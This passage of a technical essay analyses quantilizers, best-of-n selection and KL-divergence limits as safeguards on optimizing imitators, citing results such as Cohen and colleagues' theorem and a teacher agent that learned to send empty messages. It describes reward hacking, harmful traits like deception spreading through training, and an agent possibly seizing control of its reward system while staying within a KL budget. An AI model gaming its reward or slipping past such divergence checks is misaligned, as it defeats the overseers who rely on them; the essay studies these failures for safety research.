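Such harms can be hard to foresee. A trading agent might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base distribution that does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. If the agent's trades spell out a dangerous program, each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole sequence can be 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Anyone who assumed that the total harm was the sum of the harm from each minute's trade would wrongly conclude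 that the agent was at most twice as dangerous as trading at random.

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to settings where actions affect later situations. The agent moves among a finite number of states, and hidden costs depend on which states it is in. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time a policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let σ be the demonstrator's policy. Kosoy's agent maximizes

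average reward − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

where η is the largest average hidden cost that the demonstrator might have. The ratio measures how much more time the agent spends in a state than the demonstrator would. A series of ordinary-looking actions therefore incurs a large penalty if it leads somewhere the demonstrator almost never goes.

A simple rule such as "sample from the top tenth" no longer works, because not every distribution over states is reachable. Kosoy nevertheless proved that an algorithm can find the policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so this form of quantilization isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The guarantee covers only harm that depends on individual states. To cover the trading example, each state would have to include the full record of trades so far, which would create far too many states for the algorithm to be useful.

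### Carey's experiment

Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks and video games, each with a proxy reward that differs from the true goal.

| Task | Proxy reward | True goal | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers | 380 |

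To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey trained each quantilizer with five random seeds and compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The reinforcement learning agents earned high proxy rewards but did badly at the true goal in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat these agents in every task, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms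 the baselines on these tasks, which overstates how well it did against imitation.

Of the three games, only Video Pinball has a guarantee, because its hidden reward can never be positive, but quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey explains that people who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to do better at the task, so the top demonstrations really were better. The amount of data may also have mattered. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which isn't much to train a network on. Failures in these games are common and mild, so the experiment tests average performance under a bad proxy and provides little evidence about rare disasters.

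### Does a quantilizer gain power only by losing safety?

Adam Jermyn's essay considers a quantilizer built from a language model that imitates people. The user prompts the model with a task, draws 1/q answers and keeps the best. A single draw is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world or a solution to a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because people rarely produce either. Selection makes rare outputs more likely, whether they are good or bad. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. He also worries that very rare draws may imitate something other than a human.

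This is correct as a claim about guarantees, because the limit of 1/q applies to both successes and harms. But the factors by which they actually increase can differ greatly, since harms unrelated to the score don't become more frequent.

A quantilizer can be worth using even if it raises the chances of success and harm by the same factor. Suppose the programmers produce an excellent script once in a thousand tries and wipe the backups once in a million. With q = 0.01, the chance of an excellent script can rise to one in ten, while the chance of a wipe rises to at most one in 10,000, which the company can tolerate. But if the programmers produce the script the company needs only once in a billion tries, the same q raises that chance to one in ten million at best. A q small enough to make such scripts common would raise the bound on wipes far above what the company can tolerate. Jermyn's objection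 is therefore weak for tasks the demonstrator sometimes manages, but strong for tasks far beyond the demonstrator's ability.

Taylor's targeted-impact variant, which requires low impact only within a chosen domain, is meant to avoid the trade-off. Jermyn couldn't follow the argument for it and thought the variant led to the same algorithm.

A reply to Jermyn's essay argues that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not safer than generative models themselves, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. Carey's results fit this well, since the quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three tasks. They also fit Jermyn's doubts, because the quantilizers clearly beat imitation in only one. But Jermyn's comparison is the relevant one for a developer who already has a good imitator and is choosing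 between using it as it is and selecting from its output.

Selecting answers with a poor proxy can weaken the safety guarantee and also make the answers worse. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) measured how the accuracy of a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a set of math problems changed with the number of answers drawn. Accuracy was highest with one answer, so any selection with the reward model in use made the answers worse. In a synthetic test, quality peaked at eight answers and fell with more.

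Jermyn also objects to the amount of computing power required. Picking the best of 1,024 answers takes 1,024 times the computing power but adds only ten bits of optimization, since ten yes-or-no choices can single out one answer. A bigger model might be a better use of that computing power. A suggestion in the reply is to train a student model on the filtered outputs, which would move most of the computation into training.

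LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but commenters on the introductory post think one would be easy to build from a language model. A developer would sample many answers to find the score that marks the top fraction q, then use rejection sampling with that score as the threshold. One commenter considers best-of-n selection simpler and almost as good.

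## How far best-of-n selection moves the distribution

Best-of-n selection is easier to run than a quantilizer because it needs no cutoff. The company draws n scripts, times them and uses the fastest. Whether a given script is chosen depends on the others in the batch, so its density ratio varies with its rank.

### The largest of n uniform draws

Let u be a script's quantile, meaning the share of the base distribution that is no faster than it is. The median script has u = 0.5 and the fastest has u = 1. If speeds vary continuously, so that ties never happen, the quantile of a random script is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Picking the fastest of n scripts then amounts to picking the largest of n uniform random numbers. All n fall below u with probability u^n, and the derivative of u^n is the density of the largest. The base density is 1 everywhere, so this is also the density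 ratio:

Q(x)/P(x) = n·u^(n−1)

With n = 16, the very fastest scripts become 16 times as likely, and a median script becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the fastest 17% of scripts (u > 0.83) become more likely.

The ratio of a script's probability after selection to its base probability never exceeds n. A script can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The limit therefore holds for any way of choosing among the draws, even one that always picks the most harmful. But n has to count every draw, including a user's unrecorded retries.

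The same reasoning limits the harm rate. The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the n draws is, so with a base harm rate of h,

Q(harm) ≤ 1 − (1 − h)^n ≤ nh

Selection reaches the first limit when every harmful script outranks every harmless one. The company's margin is 100, so it can use best-of-100 without knowing how harm and speed are related.

Averaging over all quantiles from 0 to 1 gives the divergences:

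KL(Q‖P) = ∫ n·u^(n−1) ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n−1)/n

χ²(Q‖P) = ∫ (n·u^(n−1))² du − 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1)

| Measure | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 4 | 16 | 1,000 |
| Share of outputs that become more likely | 37% | 17% | 0.7% |
| Total variation | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| KL, new distribution first (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| KL, old distribution first (nats) | 1.61 | 12.2 | 992 |
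| Chi-squared | 1.29 | 7.26 | 499 |
| Highest possible harm rate, starting from 1 in a million | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 62,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

The KL divergence KL(old ‖ new) is infinite under conditioning but finite under best-of-n, which can still return a slow script if all n draws are slow.

As with conditioning, the KL divergence alone gives a much weaker guarantee. If we know only that a policy is 5.91 nats from the programmers, its harm rate could be as high as 48%. Knowing that the policy is best-of-1,000 lowers that upper bound to one in a thousand.

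The actual increase depends on where the harmful scripts rank by speed. If they are spread evenly through the fastest fraction t of the distribution, best-of-n multiplies their rate by (1 − (1 − t)^n)/t. When t is 1%, best-of-16 multiplies the rate by 14.9, close to its limit of 16. Best-of-1,000 multiplies it by only 100, because nearly all its winners come from the fastest 1%, and selecting for speed within that group doesn't make harmful scripts more common.

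### The KL formula is only an upper bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that ln n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Papers on language models had quoted it as the exact value for years, including Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarization and Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 study of reward models.

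Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs heads or tails with equal probability, where heads has the higher score. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n draws are tails, so it returns heads with probability 1 − 1/2^n. Even if best-of-n always returned heads, heads would be only twice as likely as under the original model, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL for the coin (nats) |
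|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The formula fails because it treats every quantile as a different output. Heads covers all the quantiles from 0.5 to 1. The expression n·u^(n−1) rises steeply over that range, but heads is a single output, so its density ratio is the average over the range. Averaging removes the variation, which lowers the divergence.

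Beirami and colleagues also show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is close when n²δ is much smaller than 1. Roughly, this means that the same output is unlikely to come up twice in n draws. For n = 1,000, δ must be far below one in a million. Long scripts can easily meet this condition, but short factual answers often can't. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B model for the capital of France, the formula was already quite inaccurate at an n of about 20.

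Another of their examples shows that the KL divergence can level off before n is large enough to make a rare output likely. A model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are about equally likely. As n grows, the divergence settles near ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because best-of-n almost always returns the second-best output. It climbs again only as n approaches 10,000.

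Suppose the top-scoring output is harmful. At n = 100, its probability has risen from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, but the KL divergence is only 1.41 nats. By n = 10,000, the model returns the harmful output 63% of the time. A developer monitoring the KL divergence would have seen almost no sign of trouble during the first hundredfold increase. Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the true KL divergence from the base probability of the selected output, but they warn that the estimate can vary widely when a rare top output may or may not appear among the samples.

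*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a more general proof. It uses the data processing inequality, the rule that passing two distributions through the same procedure cannot increase the divergence between them. The procedure here is turning a quantile into an output. The proof covers scores with ties and models with infinitely many possible outputs, and shows that the formula is exact if scores are continuous and no two outputs have the same score.

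The same argument works for many other divergences, including chi-squared and total variation, so all the divergences in the first table are upper bounds when outputs are discrete. For the Rényi divergence of order α, the bound is

D_α(Q‖P) ≤ (1/(α−1)) ln(n^α/(α(n−1) + 1))

For best-of-n with continuous scores, the Rényi divergence from the original distribution rises from ln n − (n−1)/n at order α = 1 to ln n, the logarithm of the largest possible density ratio, as α goes to infinity. The difference is always less than one nat. For conditioning, the divergence is the same at every order.

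Researchers who used the formula overestimated how far their models had moved. This error was on the cautious side, and it made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was in comparisons at equal KL.

### How much better the winner scores

Beirami and colleagues also give an upper limit on how often best-of-n can beat the base model. Best-of-n draws n outputs and the base model draws one. Without ties, each of these n + 1 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). This is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. Ties count as half a win and lower the figure. In the coin example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the base model also produces heads half the time. The win rate is measured with the same score used for selection, so a high win rate doesn't show that the output is actually better.

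The average score rises slowly with n. If speeds follow a normal distribution, the fastest of 16 scripts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the fastest of 1,000 is 3.24. Going from 16 to 1,000 draws nearly doubles the gain in speed, but it raises the limit on harm by a factor of 62.

Mroueh proves that if the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL). In the example, the bounds are 1.92 and 3.44 standard deviations, only slightly more than best-of-n achieves. Heavier tails allow larger gains. The result also helps explain the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence in RLHF experiments, which Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account does not explain.

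### Comparison with KL penalties and fixed standards

Best-of-n is also a case of soft conditioning. If the reward in KL-penalized reinforcement learning is ln u and β is 1/(n−1), the weight e^(r/β) is u^(n−1), which gives exactly the best-of-n distribution. This reward depends only on rank. A script that skips the backup check might run a hundred times faster than any other, and a reward proportional to speed could make it far more likely. Under best-of-n, it gets no more weight than if it had been the fastest by a millisecond.

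Instead of drawing a fixed number of scripts, one can keep drawing until a script passes a test, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. This is rejection sampling, so it conditions exactly on passing the test. If a script passes with probability p, the win rate is 1 − p/2. With p = 1/1,000, the method takes 1,000 draws on average, the same number as best-of-1,000, and has the same limit on harm.

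The two methods differ near the cutoff. Under exact conditioning, every script comes from the fastest thousandth. Under best-of-1,000, 37% of the selected scripts fall below that cutoff, though usually not far below. Best-of-n always stops after n draws, whereas rewind-and-repeat needs more than 3,000 draws about 5% of the time and runs forever if no script can pass.

The better method depends on whether the developer holds fixed the KL divergence or the largest density ratio. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n has the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. To match the 5.91 nats of best-of-1,000, rewind-and-repeat would use a test that one script in 368 passes. Its win rate would be 99.86% rather than 99.90%, but it could multiply the probability of a harm by at most 368 rather than 1,000. In this example, best-of-n gains 0.04 percentage points of win rate, and its worst case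 is 2.7 times as bad. If the largest density ratio is instead fixed at 1,000, rewind-and-repeat, which conditions exactly on passing the test, has the higher win rate, 99.95%, and needs the same number of draws on average.

A fixed standard has a different weakness, which is that its limit on harm varies with the job. Suppose the company wants every script to finish within one second. One script in ten might do so for a simple job, but only one in a million for a hard job. The same standard then allows up to a tenfold increase in harm on the first job and a millionfold increase on the second. The only warning is the long wait for a script that passes. Best-of-n limits the increase to a factor of n on every job.

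The company could combine the two by giving up after n failed draws. The chance of harm per request would then be at most n times the base rate. But a script that passed could still be harmful up to 1/p times as often as an ordinary one.

### Repeated rounds of selection

Developers also train models on the winners, as Meta did with Llama 2. If the new model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, and the developer then selects from its output with the same score, the effect compounds. The fastest of 16 scripts, each of which was the fastest of 16, is the fastest of 256. Five rounds of best-of-16 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-1,048,576.

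Drawing a million scripts for every one used would take a great deal of compute. Five rounds of selection need only 80 draws per training example, so a developer can apply extreme selection without any step looking extreme.

Adding up the KL divergences of the individual rounds understates how far this process can move the model. Each of the five rounds moves it at most 1.84 nats from the previous one, for a sum of 9.2 nats, but the model can end up as much as 12.9 nats from where it started. The logarithms of the largest density ratios do add up across rounds, to 5 × ln 16, or 13.9.

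*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses a similar process, in which a model first learns from human data and then trains on its own attempts. The essay favors asking the model for a reward at a fixed percentile of past rewards, and raising the target as the rewards improve. If each new model copied only attempts above the 95th percentile, a behavior could become 20 times as frequent in each round and 3.2 million times as frequent after five. The essay acknowledges that after enough rounds the model may come to treat deception or breaking vases as normal behavior that earns a high reward. As one remedy, it suggests keeping a fixed share of human data, such as 50%, in the training set.

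The table shows how much this would help in the worst case, where every harmful output outscores every harmless one. The assumptions are best-of-16 in each round and a base harm rate of one in a million.

| Round | Harm rate, training on winners only | Harm rate, half human data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 62,500 | 1 in 118,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 14,600 |
| 3 | 0.41% | 0.055% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.44% |
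| 5 | 65% | 3.4% |

With half human data, a rare harm still becomes about eight times as frequent each round, and the harm rate reaches 49% in the seventh. The human data delays the problem by about two rounds and keeps the harm rate from rising much above 50%. The growth would stop only if selection less than doubled the harm rate each round, or if the share of human data were much larger than 50%.

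Another hope in the essay is that new behaviors will appear slowly enough for people to notice and correct them. In the first column of the table, a reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs after each round has about a 23% chance of seeing a harmful output after the second round and a 98% chance after the third. That leaves two rounds to act before most outputs are harmful. Milder selection would leave more time, but only if reviewers can recognize the harm.

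### Selecting one block at a time

Selection can also compound within a single output. In blockwise best-of-n, the developer draws n candidates for each block of an output in turn, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally gives similar trade-offs between reward and KL to ordinary best-of-n, with n about ten times smaller.

Suppose a script has ten blocks and the company uses best-of-4 on each. This takes 40 block draws, about as much text as four complete scripts. But a script that scores highest in every block can become 4^10, or 1,048,576, times as likely. Best-of-4 on complete scripts would generate the same amount of text but make any script at most 4 times as likely.

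The KL divergence reflects little of this difference. Each block adds at most 0.64 nats, for a total of at most 6.4, about the same as best-of-1,600 on complete scripts. But the largest possible density ratio is more than 600 times as large when selecting block by block as it is with best-of-1,600.

As with quantilizing step by step, the full factor matters only for harms that depend on a combination of blocks. If a single command wipes the backups, and its chance of appearing in a block doesn't depend on the earlier blocks, blockwise best-of-4 makes the command at most four times as likely to appear in that block.

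### Why traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning is a more gradual kind of repeated selection, because each update makes some outputs more likely and others less so. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for what one update does to a trait that the reward doesn't mention. Let w(x) be the density ratio of output x after the update and s(x) the amount of the trait it shows. Then

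new average of s − old average of s = Cov(w, s)

where the covariance is over the old distribution. The proof takes one line, since the new average of s is the old average of w·s, and w always averages 1. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. There is a second term for traits whose measurement changes as the model does, such as a pattern in its internal activations.

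If s is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for others, the change in the harm rate is the original rate h times the average density ratio of harmful outputs minus 1. For best-of-n, the density ratio w is n·u^(n−1), so harm becomes more common exactly when harmful outputs rank high enough for this expression to average more than 1 among them, which can happen even if nobody rewards harm itself.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, which was sometimes wrong, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model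 followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, following a hint that is right half the time earns more reward on average than guessing.

The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured rise in hint-following. The equation is an identity and always holds, so the experiment tested only whether a manageable number of samples is enough to estimate it. That was true for hint-following, but the estimates used about a thousand responses per update for each version of the hint, and a sample that size would almost never include a one-in-a-million harm. The calculation also needs the updated model's probabilities, so it can explain a change but not predict it.

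The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict how behaviors spread during reinforcement learning. It combines how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning, when the model has only learned to imitate examples, with how much better the behavior scores than the alternatives. Across 318 training runs, this combination predicted the spread of behaviors more accurately than their initial frequency alone.

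In the report's model of GRPO, the boost a behavior gets from each batch is proportional to how often it appears. At the same average advantage, a behavior that occurs once in a million outputs gets a boost 100,000 times smaller than one that occurs once in ten. Best-of-16 with perfect retraining, by contrast, can make the rare behavior 16 times as frequent, and 16 times as likely to be noticed, in the first round. If the GRPO model holds for very rare behaviors, the best-of-n calculation greatly overstates how fast reinforcement learning would initially spread them.

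The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to examine when training favors reward-seeking (reasoning about how to get reward) over behaviors that simply happen to earn reward. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. More diversity is needed when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.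 One possible reason is that, under repeated selection, a trick that works in one of ten environments gains only from the training done there, while a strategy that works in all ten gains from every round.

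## What happens when the imitator is only an approximation of the human

No training process produces an exact copy of the programmers, and nobody can measure the largest density ratio between an imitator and the people it learned from. Suppose instead that the imitator's distribution M lies within ε of the programmers' distribution P in total variation. The imitator then wipes the backups with probability at most h + ε. If the company conditions on an event E to which the imitator gives probability p, that rate can rise by a factor of up to 1/p, so

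M(H|E) ≤ M(H)/p ≤ (h + ε)/p

Conditioning magnifies modeling error and the programmers' own harm rate by the same factor, and the error is usually much larger to begin with. If h is one in a million and both ε and p are one in a thousand, the bound is 1.001, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The table gives the bound for other values, with h still at one in a million.

| Modeling error ε | No conditioning | p = 1/10 | p = 1/1,000 |
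|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copy) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 990 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 999 | 1% | No limit |

An ordinary error can cause the worst case. Suppose the programmers always finish their scripts, but the imitator stops writing early in one script out of a thousand. A script that deletes the old backups and ends before making new ones runs very fast. If all the unfinished scripts are like this, they make up the entire fastest thousandth, so every script the company keeps deletes the backups without replacing them.

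With an exact copy, the company could reassure itself by timing scripts from past incidents and checking that few of them were fast. That evidence is worth much less here. Conditioning on E can multiply the total variation distance between the two distributions by up to 1/p, which gives

M(H|E) ≤ P(H|E) + ε/p

Even if the programmers' fast scripts never wipe the backups, the second term remains. The company would have to study harmful scripts written by the imitator itself, which are hard to collect at a rate of one in a million.

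### Why the errors gather among rare outputs

If the unfinished scripts ran no faster than the others, selecting for speed would leave their share at one in a thousand. But there are reasons to expect a model's errors to be most common among the kinds of output being selected for, and one is lack of data. A training set of a million scripts contains only a thousand from the fastest thousandth, and on average one that wipes the backups. Training minimizes the average loss, and mistakes about such rare scripts hardly affect it.

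*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about language models in general. It adds that outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion are too rare to check by plain sampling, but a widely used model will eventually produce them. The paper instead studies estimators that multiply the conditional probabilities of reaching successively higher scores.

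Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to tell where a language model's estimates are wrong. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using a GPT-2 model to generate an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained other models on a million sequences from this language and compared those models' probabilities with the true ones. The trained models underestimated the probability of new sequences from the language, and the underestimate was worse for rarer sequences. The models also gave too much probability to ill-formed sequences made by altering genuine ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

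The rare good outputs that the company is selecting for are less likely than they should be, and some of the missing probability has gone to outputs the demonstrators would almost never write.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) analyzes a toy model whose text goes wrong whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. Human text contains so many rare words that more training data keeps adding new ones seen only once, so the chance of this failure falls very slowly. Cao and colleagues also compared how uncertain real models are about their own text with how well they predict human text. The two would match in an accurate model, but in the pretrained models they tested, uncertainty grew as the generated text got longer, a sign that errors were accumulating.

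The tested models had roughly half a billion to 70 billion parameters. On encyclopedia articles and stories, larger models were nearly as miscalibrated as smaller ones. At the rate of improvement the theory predicts for stories, reducing the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. Code has a shorter tail, and the rate measured for it implies about 2,000 times as much data. That is more encouraging for the company with the server scripts, but the study measured only whether output was incoherent, not whether it was harmful.

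Developers often deal with derailment by cutting off the least likely tokens at each step. Cao and colleagues point out that this improves the text but makes it less diverse. If a company selects from the output, truncation may remove many of the worst errors but also some of the excellent scripts the company hoped to find.

### Training controls the wrong direction

A language model is trained to minimize KL(P‖M), where P is the human distribution and M is the model's. This loss is high if the model gives very little probability to things people write, but it rises only slightly if the model occasionally produces things people would never write. Suppose a model imitates programmers perfectly, except that one in a thousand of its scripts is one no programmer would write. This adds about a thousandth of a nat per script to the loss. For a script of 1,000 tokens, that is a millionth of a nat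 per token, far too little to notice in a training curve. Yet conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand event can select only those scripts.

Safety after selection requires closeness in the other direction, KL(Q‖P), where Q is the policy the company actually runs. The company can limit KL(Q‖M), because it has the model M. But KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so small values of KL(Q‖M) and KL(P‖M) don't put any limit on KL(Q‖P). In the example from Cohen and colleagues (2024), the model and the policy occasionally perform an act that the trusted person never does. KL(P‖M) is then tiny and KL(Q‖M) is zero, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

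Limiting the total variation distance from the base policy can be worse. The same paper considers an agent that maximizes reward within a fixed limit of this kind. Such an agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward, even if the base policy perfectly copies a trustworthy person. If the reward is flawed so that its optimal actions are dangerous, the agent shifts as much probability to them as the limit allows.

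### In a new situation, a simple policy is cheap

The failure of the triangle inequality shows that a model can allow bad behavior. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues (2024) is more worrying because it describes a kind of imitator that always allows it, even though its predictions are in other respects about as good as predictions can be.

A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of candidate policies and a prior weight for each. As it observes the demonstrator, it shifts weight toward the candidates that predicted the observed actions well. Its prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of all the candidates' predictions. In the theorem, the candidates are all the policies that a computer program can express, and each additional bit of program length halves the prior weight, so simpler policies start with more weight. This idealized form of prediction is called Solomonoff induction.

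Now suppose something happens for the first time. Call this event E. Take any candidate ν that has predicted the demonstrator well, and write a modified program ν′ that does the same as ν until E happens and from then on follows π*, a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The modified program needs some extra code to recognize E, compute the reward, and search for a policy that scores close enough to the maximum. Let Δ be the number of extra bits. Then

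w(ν′) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · w(ν)

where w is the prior weight. The demonstrator's record can't change this ratio. Before E, the two programs made identical predictions, so every observation counted equally for both. After E there are no observations yet. The same construction works for every candidate, so at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight lies on programs that follow π* from now on. For any sequence of future actions,

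ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π*(actions)

The log-ratio between π* and the imitator therefore never exceeds Δ bits, and neither does its average:

KL(π*‖ξ) ≤ Δ ln 2 nats

If Δ is 100 bits, the agent can pursue reward almost perfectly for the rest of its existence while diverging from the imitator by a total of only 69 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats per action would allow this after 7,000 actions. The bound is the same even if the human demonstrator would never behave like π*, because the imitator's training data does not show what the demonstrator does after E.

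The inequality for ξ also means that π* has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ relative to the imitator. Capping the density ratio, as a quantilizer does, therefore doesn't help with this problem unless the cap is below 2^Δ. In practice, sampling offers some protection not covered by the theorem, because finding π* by drawing from the imitator could take around 2^100 attempts, too many to be feasible. But reinforcement learning can reach very unlikely behavior by gradually reinforcing steps toward it.

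More training data hardly helps. It makes some events familiar, so the simplest event that is still new takes longer to describe, and Δ grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that Δ eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the simplest kind of new event, the arrival of a particular time step. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as "ten to the power of a billion", so some future time step always has a fairly short description. An agent can save its KL allowance by imitating people until then.

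The theorem concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which is not computable. Whether neural networks resemble it closely enough for the argument to carry over is an open question. The theorem also shows only that there is a policy with near-maximal reward and a small KL divergence from the imitator. That such a policy would be harmful is a separate premise, which Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work on agents that maximize imperfect rewards. An agent might, for example, get the most reward by taking control of the system that issues it. The near-maximal reward is what the imitator's own model of the world predicts, and an agent has to be capable enough to find the policy.

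### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, the version of Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and the researchers trained the teacher's side by reinforcement learning. After each reply from the student, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

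Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, but here the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore gave the teacher a fixed budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, and built the policy so that it couldn't exceed it. They raised the budget gradually during training. Three runs used 20 nats and four used 10, but they discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

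The trained teachers came to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to bring an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Because empty messages are short, the teacher could collect this reward many times before the conversation ended. Most of the KL divergence from Mixtral came at the start. After several empty messages in a row, more of them became likely under Mixtral itself, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could also switch from double to single spacing, which fitted in more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't reliably keep the student silent, but it used nearly all of the allowed divergence trying.

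GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the less optimized teacher each time.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained vs. 10 nats | Untrained, 84.7% | Untrained, 71.0% |
| Untrained vs. 20 nats | Untrained, 88.7% | Untrained, 96.0% |
| 10 nats vs. 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total KL budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A low KL divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation, and they advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

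The experiment gives good support to the theory's claim that an agent can incur a one-time penalty to move a predictive model into a simple pattern, then stay there with little further penalty. It didn't test whether near-maximal reward generally comes from simple policies. Silence is simple regardless of its sentiment score. The experiment also didn't involve a rare or serious harm.

It is also unclear how much of the drift occurred because Mixtral copies humans imperfectly. Even with a perfect copy, a budget of 10 nats would permit any behavior found in one conversation out of e^10, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers stay silent in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent is further from the human data than from the model. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no way to measure it.

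In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter likened the result to adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a classifier to make large mistakes. In both cases, an optimizer searches for flaws in a model where the model is supposed to be reliable. The commenter suggested measuring how normal an output looks at several scales, for instance in a summary as well as token by token, though nobody in the discussion tested this. A transcript of two people saying nothing might look ordinary at each token but odd in summary.

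### An imitator that uses the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the average over candidate policies with a minimum. They take the design from the imitator in Cohen and colleagues (2022), which hands decisions back to the demonstrator when its candidates disagree. It ranks the candidates by current weight and keeps those that have at least a fraction α of the combined weight of themselves and everything ranked above them. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives:

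ν(a) = min over plausible candidates m of m(a)

These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the candidates disagree, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the leftover probability.

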